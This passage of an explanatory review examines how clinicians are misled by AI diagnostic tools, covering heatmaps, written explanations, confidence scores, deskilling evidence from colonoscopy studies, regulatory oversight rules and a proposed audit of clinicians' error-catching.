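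2. At each position, it multiplies every grid's value by that grid's weight, adds the results, and replaces any negative total with zero.
3. It stretches the combined grid to the size of the image and turns the numbers into colours.

If three grids have the values 4, 1 and 2 at some position, and their weights are 0.5, 1 and −0.5, the heat there is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2.

The heatmap shows roughly which parts of the image the model used, but not how it used them. The grід may be as coarse as seven squares by seven, so a chest drain and the edge of a collapsed lung can fall in the same square. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* notes that Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions, and that other kinds of heatmap can change substantially after small changes to the image. Sánchez adds that these explanations are approximations calculated after the prediction, and that different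 methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

A heatmap's colours can also mislead. Developers often rescale a heatmap to run from 0 to 1, as *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer* describes. If they rescale each heatmap separately, the hottest spot is always 1, however weak the evidence, so a low-confidence prediction can look as vivid as a high-confidence one. And if a model fails to respond to an unusual cancer, the heatmap may leave that spot uncoloured, which doesn't help the radiologist with an omission error.

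### Do heatmaps expose wrong answers?

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues found that heatmaps roughly halved the number of AI errors that radiologists followed. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with an AI's ratings, then with the ratings and heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. AuntMinnieEurope reported the results in *AI can mislead radiologists*.

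When radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own, they followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases without a heatmap and 17.8% with one. Among the least experienced readers, heatmaps lowered the rate from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced readers were misled in 30.0% of cases without heatmaps and still in about one in six with them. Having the radiologists read first gave little protection, since without heatmaps they dropped a correct reading for the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases.

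There were only two radiologists at each level of experience. Each read 30 altered cases in which the AI's rating came first, so the fall from 41.7% to 20.0% is a fall from 25 to 12 out of 60 readings. The heatmaps came in the last round, when the readers had already seen the images twice. The researchers' adjusted estimate is smaller than the raw one and implies a fall from 36.1% to about 24% rather than 18%.

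The way the researchers created the errors may matter even more. They changed the AI's rating after the model had produced it, so the heatmap probably still reflected the original rating, and a radiologist could have noticed the mismatch. When the model itself is wrong, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation as the answer and is more likely to agree with it.

An older and much larger experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), tested errors of that second kind. In it, 457 hospital clinicians reviewed written cases and chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and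 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The clinicians' training may also explain part of the contrast. Clinicians can recognize a heatmap that highlights an irrelevant part of an X-ray as a warning only if they know that part is irrelevant. The clinicians in the older experiment were mostly not radiologists, whereas Pesapane and colleagues tested specialists on the images they read every day.

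With rare diseases, even specialists may lack that knowledge. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested an AI that suggests rare genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Wrong suggestions either had no significant effect or misled participants, with or without heatmaps. After a wrong suggestion, participants' confidence fell slightly more with a heatmap (0.15 points) than without one (0.06 points), but the uncertainty was large.

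### Written explanations

A language model's explanation can be just as fluent when the diagnosis is wrong. For the 79-year-old woman, the model might justify a diagnosis of gastritis by writing that she has had nausea since the previous morning, has no chest pain and has a normal ECG. These facts are all true, but the explanation is misleading because it leaves out her age, her diabetes and the detail about the stairs.

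*Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment comparing written and visual explanations, found that correct explanations beside a wrong AI answer misled people into agreeing with it. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the broader problem of persuasive explanations creating unwarranted trust.

Written explanations had a striking effect on beginners in a trial by Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They gave 111 medical students 25 multiple-choice questions with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a plausible but false one. The students had not yet begun their main clinical placements. Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, reports the scores:

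| | Correct answers | Average confidence (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21% | 1.42 |
| Correct explanation | 23% | 1.90 |
| False explanation | 9% | 1.92 |

Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about the same amount. In the group with false explanations, 70% of wrong answers were the option the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the group without explanations.

The trial is weaker evidence about practising doctors than it first appears. If the questions had five options, guessing would get 20% right, so the students had almost no correct answers of their own to defend. It is also unclear why false explanations drew so many students to a particular answer while correct ones drew almost none to the right one. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to an answer. If so, the trial doesn't show that false explanations are more persuasive than true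 ones.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of skin disease, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, that tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians. Written explanations raised the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Experienced physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, and they deferred to wrong advice less than medical students did.

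This is more encouraging than the mammography results from Dratsch and colleagues, in which even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong ratings. One possible reason is that the physicians listed possible diagnoses, so they could add the AI's suggestion without removing their own. Their accuracy may also have held steady because few of their answers were right to begin with.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians became more deferential when they saw the AI's answer first, particularly if it came with a written explanation. The study also found that people did much better than the AI on images with atypical signs. A persuasive explanation could lead them to abandon a correct answer on those images.

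### Confidence scores

Dratsch suggested to RSNA that showing physicians the probability of each AI output could reduce automation bias. Physicians could then spend less time on high-probability outputs and examine the rest more closely. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that on average they match how often the AI is right.

To help physicians spot wrong answers, a confidence score has to be lower on the cases the AI gets wrong, and calibration alone does not ensure this. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses 880 of 1,000 patients and reports 88% confidence for every one. It would be perfectly calibrated, but the physician could not use the score to tell which 120 answers were wrong.

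Even a calibrated confidence score that varies from case to case can fail on unusual presentations. In an invented example, an AI reports 95% confidence in some cases and 60% in others, and each figure matches its average accuracy across the cases that receive it.

| Confidence shown | Patients | AI right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, typical | 730 | 718 | 98% |
| 95%, unusual | 70 | 42 | 60% |
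| 60%, typical | 170 | 108 | 64% |
| 60%, unusual | 30 | 12 | 40% |

A physician who rechecks only the answers with 60% confidence will review 62 of the AI's 74 errors on typical patients (84%), but 18 of its 46 errors on unusual ones (39%). The physician can't correct for this without knowing which patients are unusual. The hospital could calibrate the score separately for unusual patients if it had enough past cases with confirmed diagnoses, but there are very few for rare diseases.

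A wrong risk estimate can also lead clinicians to make worse decisions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents assessed breast images alongside an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. They chose the right next step in 126 of 150 assessments when the estimate was right and in 101 of 150 when the researchers had made it wrong. Accuracy fell markedly among residents early in their training but stayed stable among advanced residents.

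Better confidence scores would still be useful. The Decoder describes a test of AI models on X-rays that gives full points for a confident right answer, deducts the same number for a confident wrong one, and gives zero for "I don't know". This scoring provides some incentive to admit uncertainty, but a confident answer still gains points on average whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, which is a low bar for a diagnosis.

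### Training in the limits of AI

Training physicians to understand AI does not reliably stop them from following its errors. In a 2026 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases. NEJM Clinician reports that they could consult ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, and that about 70% in each of the two groups did. One group saw ChatGPT's ordinary suggestions. The other saw suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three cases. The second group was 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, depending on the measure.

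If those scores are averages over all six cases, and the errors in three cases didn't affect accuracy on the other three, accuracy on the cases with errors fell by about twice as much as the average. This is a large drop for people who had recently learned that language models make mistakes.

But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. The course gave considerable protection if untrained physicians would have lost 30 points, but almost none if they would have lost 15. To find out, researchers would have to assign physicians at random to take the course or not, then show half of each group the planted errors.

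A general course may also teach the wrong thing. Knowing that language models sometimes invent facts doesn't help a physician recognise that gastritis is the wrong diagnosis for this woman. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that doctors need to understand a model's failures in their own local population. An emergency department could teach its staff that its AI tends to rank heart attack too low in older patients without chest pain, and show them real cases it got wrong. This seems more promising than a general course because physicians learn when to be suspicious, but it can cover only failures the hospital has already found.

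### Prompts to think again

A simpler remedy is to remind clinicians to question their first answer. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught medical students to do this, for example by looking for a second diagnosis after finding the first. The training did not significantly reduce their errors. The participants were students, so the result might not hold for experienced doctors, but it fits the finding by Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues that a second look is not enough. A student who has never learned that a heart attack can cause nausea may reconsider a diagnosis of gastritis and choose gallstones instead.

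Warnings about AI error can work when people can check the answer themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students pretended to be clinicians and looked for a made-up rare disease in tissue images, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third no information. Warning people about errors made them take on less of the AI's bias.

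The task was much easier than diagnosing a rare disease, though, because the students only had to judge the mixture of two colours of cells in each image. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice on real chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. A warning may make clinicians doubt the AI, but they still need a way to work out which of its answers are wrong.

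Researchers have also tried to make the warning specific to each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a prompt that Qazi's team designed for a later trial. The prompt shows physicians the language model's overall accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Such a signal would help with the 79-year-old woman only if the model's confidence in gastritis were lower than usual, and AI confidence often stays high on unusual cases.

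## Does routine use of AI weaken clinicians' own diagnostic skill?

Routine use of AI may weaken clinicians' diagnostic skill, but the evidence conflicts. In one study, experienced doctors who had begun using AI on some days found fewer precancerous growths on the days without it. Two other studies found no lasting decline. All three concern colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, and none tested how well doctors recognise rare diseases.

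Every way of checking an AI's diagnosis depends on the clinician's own skill, such as knowing to ask the 79-year-old woman about the stairs.

### How a skill could fade

Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of unaided practice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of accountants who had relied on an automated system, though not an AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

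Clinicians may also search less carefully. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was marking polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall. If that becomes a habit, it could persist when the AI is off.

A third explanation is that clinicians move from doing a task to supervising it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But watching gives that person little practice, and taking over in an unusual situation can require more skill than the routine work did. A hospital creates the same problem if AI handles typical patients and clinicians step in only for the exceptions.

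Some loss of practice may be acceptable if it lets doctors concentrate on other parts of their work. In a letter about the Polish study described below, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists with AI may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each polyp. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

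A fall in unaided performance can therefore mean that doctors have forgotten what a subtle growth looks like, or that they still know but aren't looking as hard. The second problem should be much quicker to fix.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

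The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

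The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. It fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

The doctors' detection rate stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy for advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer. They found six cancers before and eight after. Any loss of skill may therefore have affected mainly the detection of less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were so uncommon that the study could have missed a fall of almost half in their detection rate.

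### Did AI cause the fall?

The trial began allocating AI by date only after the centres had introduced it, so the comparison between the periods before and after its introduction was not randomised. Anything else that changed that winter could also have affected the result.

Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The four centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and their colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The second group of patients was also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and included more men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but for 37% of the patients they didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy.

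The colonoscopies done with AI give a further reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If it had done the same in Poland and nothing else had changed, the rate with AI would have been about 36%. The actual rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Either this AI helped little, or something was lowering detection whether the AI was on or off. The cause could have been the different patients, the heavier workload, or doctors searching less carefully even with AI.

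The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 male endoscopists fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Some of this unevenness is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of people with an unusually good result to get a more ordinary one next time. Regression to the mean could also explain the overall fall, but only if the doctors as a group had been unusually lucky before they started using AI.

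Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, so the passage of time probably didn't cause the decline. But the same argument makes it hard to believe that the doctors forgot how to recognise adenomas. Reduced effort is more plausible, and the researchers suggest something similar, that relying on AI leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors' performance might recover quickly. The study couldn't test this because the doctors were still using AI on other days when the study ended.

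In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors said their study offered hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions. AI probably contributed to the fall, but the study can't show how much.

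### Two studies that found no lasting decline

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

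They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running score that moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when they don't. A change in the score's slope shows a change in the doctor's detection rate. When working without AI, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced maintained a higher rate than before, and the others showed no significant change.

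Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide some harm from AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* adds that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI on its research team.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, raises a different concern about the Japanese data. Doctors found more of the larger adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The difference is too large to dismiss as chance, but invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small polyps, so it seems more likely that the patients examined without AI included more people with cancer, despite the matching.

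The other study comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six of them had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done 100 to 1,000. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

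| Share with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. After the researchers took it away, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, adjusting for differences between patients. Three of the experienced doctors had lower rates and three had higher ones.

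The Norwegian study found no significant change, but a decline is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian figures also would not have shown a decline limited to very small polyps.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest any loss of skill may disappear over time after AI is removed. This fits the idea that the Polish doctors were making less effort. But nobody measured the Norwegian doctors' unaided performance during the months they had AI, so the study can't show that it fell and then recovered. The Japanese results also fit this explanation poorly, because doctors there continued to use AI in some rooms and still didn't get worse without it.

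In a review of evidence that AI exposure weakens unaided performance, Sánchez found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. The Japanese and Norwegian results make a large and permanent loss among experienced endoscopists less likely, but they do not rule out a temporary one.

### Does the benefit outweigh the possible loss?

A modest loss of unaided skill might be acceptable if AI helps experienced doctors enough when they use it. The results of two recent studies seem to conflict on whether it does.

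In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 914 patients at five German practices to colonoscopy with or without AI. The ten examiners, who all had more than ten years' experience, found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with AI and 32.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

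The far larger American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), used data from more than 334,000 colonoscopies at hospitals for US military veterans. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities that did not. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the benefit did not vary with years of experience, and even doctors who had already found adenomas in over 65% of patients improved.

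The German result is consistent with this, because its plausible range, from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 7.7, includes the American gain of about 4.9 points relative to the control facilities. Lux and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference of 9 points, and they estimate that they would have needed more than 6,000 patients in each group to confirm a difference as small as the one they observed.

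Budzyń and colleagues suspect that many trials exaggerate AI's benefit, because the doctors who work without AI in the control group also use it on other patients and may have become worse without it. This can't explain the gain in the American study, because the comparison facilities had not received the devices.

A rough calculation shows when the benefit would outweigh the loss. Let *b* be the gain in detection when AI is on, *d* the loss when it is off, and *f* the share of colonoscopies done with it. Overall detection rises if

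*f* × *b* > (1 − *f*) × *d*,

which means that *f* must be greater than *d* ÷ (*b* + *d*). With the American gain of 4.9 points and the whole Polish fall of 6.0 points, AI would have to be on in more than 55% of colonoscopies. About three-quarters of the American endoscopists who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies, so on these figures their patients would benefit overall.

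However, this calculation measures how many adenomas doctors find, not which ones. Unaided skill also matters when AI is on, because the doctor still has to find the growths that the AI doesn't mark. The American facilities found more adenomas with AI but no more sessile serrated lesions, a less common type of growth that is often flat and can also lead to cancer. Dominitz and colleagues had no record of which colonoscopies used AI, and they describe AI's effect on unaided skill as undetermined.

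The catch-rate formula gives a rough idea of how a loss of skill could affect other specialties. In the earlier example, a children's radiologist caught 42% of the AI's errors but would have read 80% of those cases correctly without AI. If routine AI use reduced the radiologist's unaided accuracy by a fifth, as in the Polish study, that 80% would fall to 64% and the catch rate to about 36%. The radiologist would then miss about six more of every 100 AI errors, and measuring the AI's average accuracy would not reveal the change.

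### Trainees who never learn the skill

Physicians worry more about trainees losing skills to AI than about losing their own. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 70% were somewhat or very concerned that AI would cause current medical students and residents to lose skills, while 28% were somewhat or very concerned about losing their own. Concern about their own skills was more common among physicians with under ten years in practice (35%) than among those with over 30 (21%).

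*Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports a survey by the publisher Wolters Kluwer in which 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Such surveys don't show whether skills have declined. Doctors often can't tell when their diagnoses are wrong, so they may also fail to notice a decline in their skill.

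One concern about trainees is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the task during training. A senior endoscopist who relies on AI for a year still has decades of unaided practice to draw on, but a trainee who has always had AI does not. The physician may have learned to suspect a heart attack in a tired, nauseous 79-year-old by getting a similar case wrong years ago. A trainee who sees an AI's list of diagnoses before thinking of any may never make that mistake or learn from it.

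The clearest experiment comes from software engineering. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

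One short task is very different from years of medical training. The engineers may also have learned less because they put less effort into a task they never expected to repeat. But the experiment shows that a person can complete a task with AI and learn less from it than they would have without AI.

In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov of Sheba Medical Center in Israel warn that endoscopists may wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. They worry especially about trainees, who might never learn to look the way the best endoscopists do. Speaking to GI & Hepatology News, Jason Dominitz also asked whether trainees will learn to look for green boxes rather than polyps.

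A trainee who learns from an AI's marks may also learn to miss what the AI misses. If the AI reliably marks raised polyps but often misses flat ones, the trainee sees hundreds of marked raised polyps and few marked flat ones. The trainee would then tend to miss flat polyps too, which would raise the double-fault rate even if the trainee's average performance looked good.

### Can AI teach?

AI helps trainees detect adenomas while they are using it. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* includes a trial from Hong Kong in which trainees found adenomas in 57.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 44.5% without it. In a Chinese trial, novices missed 18.8% of adenomas with AI and 43.7% without it, while experts without AI missed 27.0%.

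These results don't show that the trainees learned anything, because nobody tested them again without the AI. The Norwegian study did test doctors after AI was removed. The less experienced doctors found more polyps then than before AI was introduced (36.3% against 31.9%), but almost all of this apparent learning disappeared after adjustment for changes in their patients. The later patients were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, a group in which the doctors found fewer polyps.

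These doctors' colonoscopies before and after AI were about 17 months apart on average. One might expect doctors at that stage to improve in that time, with or without AI. Perhaps they had already plateaued, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest trainees do after a few hundred colonoscopies, or perhaps AI interfered with their learning. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparison group of trainees who never used AI. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

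*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively compared the independent work of six Polish endoscopists, some trained with AI and some without, and reported better results for those trained with AI. This is encouraging, but with six people the difference could easily come from who happened to be in each group.

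How trainees use the AI probably matters more than whether they have it. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition include practice and good feedback. Trainees lose some of that practice if the AI marks a polyp before they have looked. If it shows its marks only after they have searched, they keep the practice and also get immediate feedback, which doctors otherwise often lack. But that feedback is useful only if it is right, and trainees are more likely to learn a mistake from the AI on unusual cases. For those cases, trainees would learn more from patients whose diagnoses were confirmed by later tests.

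Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for trainees in particular.

### Does recognition of unusual cases fade faster?

Finding adenomas is routine work. The American doctors found at least one adenoma in about half of their patients and the Polish doctors in about a quarter, so even an endoscopist who relies heavily on AI still sees many of them. The ability to recognise unusual presentations may fade faster because clinicians get much less practice at it, but none of these studies tested this.

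Suppose an emergency physician sees 200 patients a year with nausea, four of whom are having a heart attack. If the physician reads an AI's list first for nine patients in ten, he or she diagnoses only 20 a year unaided. The physician still gets regular practice at recognising stomach trouble, but diagnoses a heart attack like this unaided only about once every two and a half years.

Clinicians have less skill to lose with very rare diseases. A family doctor who would see a disease once in fifty years knows it only from reading, so using AI takes away no practice in diagnosing it. An AI that sometimes suggests the disease might even refresh the doctor's memory of it. The possible loss of skill is therefore more worrying for common diseases with atypical signs, and for patients or images that are unlike the AI's training data but familiar to the clinician. An experienced clinician also has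 the best chance of catching the AI's mistakes in these cases.

Sessile serrated lesions offer a partial test, since they look different from ordinary adenomas and take more effort to spot. Budzyń and colleagues left them out of their detection rate. In their reply to the letters, they agree that the loss of skill could be greater for these lesions, but say trials need to test this. In the Japanese study, by contrast, the better detectors' improvement without AI extended to serrated lesions, according to the editorial on that study.

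A proper test would need many more patients than the Polish study had. In the German trial, doctors working without AI found serrated lesions in about 9% of patients. By a rough calculation, a study would need 2,900 unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 2,900 afterward to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 9% to 7%. For a presentation that affects one patient in a thousand, waiting for enough cases would be impractical, so researchers would have to test clinicians on cases collected in advance.

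## How can a hospital tell whether its clinicians still catch the AI's errors?

A hospital can only tell by measuring how often its clinicians catch the AI's errors, which the main rules on medical AI don't require. Measuring this is hardest for unusual presentations, because a single hospital sees few AI errors in such cases each year.

### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the AI, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also monitor the system according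 to the developer's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

Both articles aim to give clinicians the means to catch errors, but neither requires anyone to measure how often they do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A hospital with trained staff and an override button could pass a checklist even if its clinicians caught almost none of the AI's errors.

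These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The start date is now 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The law firm CMS notes that those products include medical devices, so the later date will apply to much diagnostic AI.

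The US FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device. One criterion, quoted in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that the developer intends clinicians to be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Because this criterion concerns the software's purpose, meeting it doesn't show how often clinicians catch a wrong recommendation.

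Law firms differ in how they describe the guidance on urgent decisions, which matter most in an emergency department. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that software for time-critical decisions remains a medical device, and that the FDA warns of automation bias when time is short. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the language that automatically classified such software as a device. It adds that the agency will now consider time pressure and the level of automation when it applies the criterion on independent review.

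Brazil's federal medical council, CFM (2026), gives the strongest protection to doctors who disagree with an AI. Its resolution, in force since late August 2026, bars penalties for doctors who choose not to follow an AI's advice, provided they act according to technical and ethical standards. Hospitals may not set targets or policies that override doctors' decisions. The resolution also calls for monitoring the AI's output, including differences in accuracy between population groups.

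The resolution classes an AI as medium risk if it supports important decisions without carrying them out, on the presumption that the responsible doctor and other controls will prevent harm. But it doesn't require hospitals to measure how often doctors catch the AI's errors, which would test that presumption.

### How blame can sway a clinician

Doctors may decide whether to accept an AI's advice partly by considering who will be blamed if the decision is wrong. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026), a position statement on heart ultrasound, reports no clear consensus on who is liable when AI contributes to a harmful diagnosis. Doctors therefore have to guess how a court or an employer would judge their decision.

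Suppose a doctor puts the chance that the AI is wrong at *p*, and expects blame *A* for accepting a wrong answer and blame *R* for rejecting a right one. A doctor who cared only about blame would reject the AI's answer when

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *R*,

which means when *p* is greater than *R* ÷ (*A* + *R*). If the two kinds of blame are equal, the doctor rejects the answer once it seems more likely wrong than right. If rejecting a right answer brings three times as much blame, the doctor goes along with the AI until it seems at least 75% likely to be wrong.

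Which kind of blame is greater probably depends on whether the AI has flagged a problem. An endocrinologist who dismisses a flag for thyroid cancer leaves a record that will look bad if the patient does have cancer. For the 79-year-old woman, fear of blame could lead the physician either to accept the AI's diagnosis or to check it. The physician could point out that the AI listed gastritis first, but would still be responsible for a missed heart attack, and a troponin test is an inexpensive way to avoid that blame. Fear of liability may therefore make clinicians follow an AI's warnings too readily and order more tests when it gives none.

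Brazil's resolution reduces *R*, but not to zero. The CFM holds doctors responsible for deciding not to use an AI, and fully responsible for what they do with an AI's help. It promises to protect them from undue liability for failures attributable only to the AI, if they can show that they used it diligently and critically.

In the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected an AI's blood-clot flags less often over time. That decline fits this account, but growing trust in the AI could also explain it. Researchers could now run a better test in Brazil by comparing how often doctors there overrule the same AI before and after August 2026.

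### Why no single clinician would notice

Even a vigilant clinician sees too few patients to notice that an AI has become unreliable. A well-known example is a sepsis risk score from Epic, the electronic health record company. Researchers reported in 2021 that the score had missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis at a hospital that used it routinely. Sánchez gives its AUC as 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and notes that routine use had not revealed the problem. The figures describe an old version of the software, but hospitals still face the same difficulty.

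Doctors and nurses caught some of the sepsis cases the AI missed, since they can recognise sepsis without an alert. But a nurse who recognises sepsis in a patient the AI didn't flag learns only that the AI missed one case, which any AI will sometimes do.

In an invented example, a hospital expects its AI to flag 60% of sepsis patients, but it flags only a third. A doctor who treats six such patients in a year sees two flagged, when three or four were expected. Even if the AI were working as promised, the doctor would see two or fewer about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a problem. Across 600 patients, the hospital would count about 200 flagged instead of 360, a gap too large to plausibly be chance. To make that count, someone has to collect the cases and establish which patients had sepsis, including those diagnosed days later on another ward.

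### The paired-error audit

Amoei and colleagues propose a way to do this before the hospital starts relying on an AI. Their audit compares the clinician and the AI on the same patients:

1. The hospital decides how it will establish the right diagnosis and sets the thresholds the AI must meet.
2. A clinician records a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the AI's answer.
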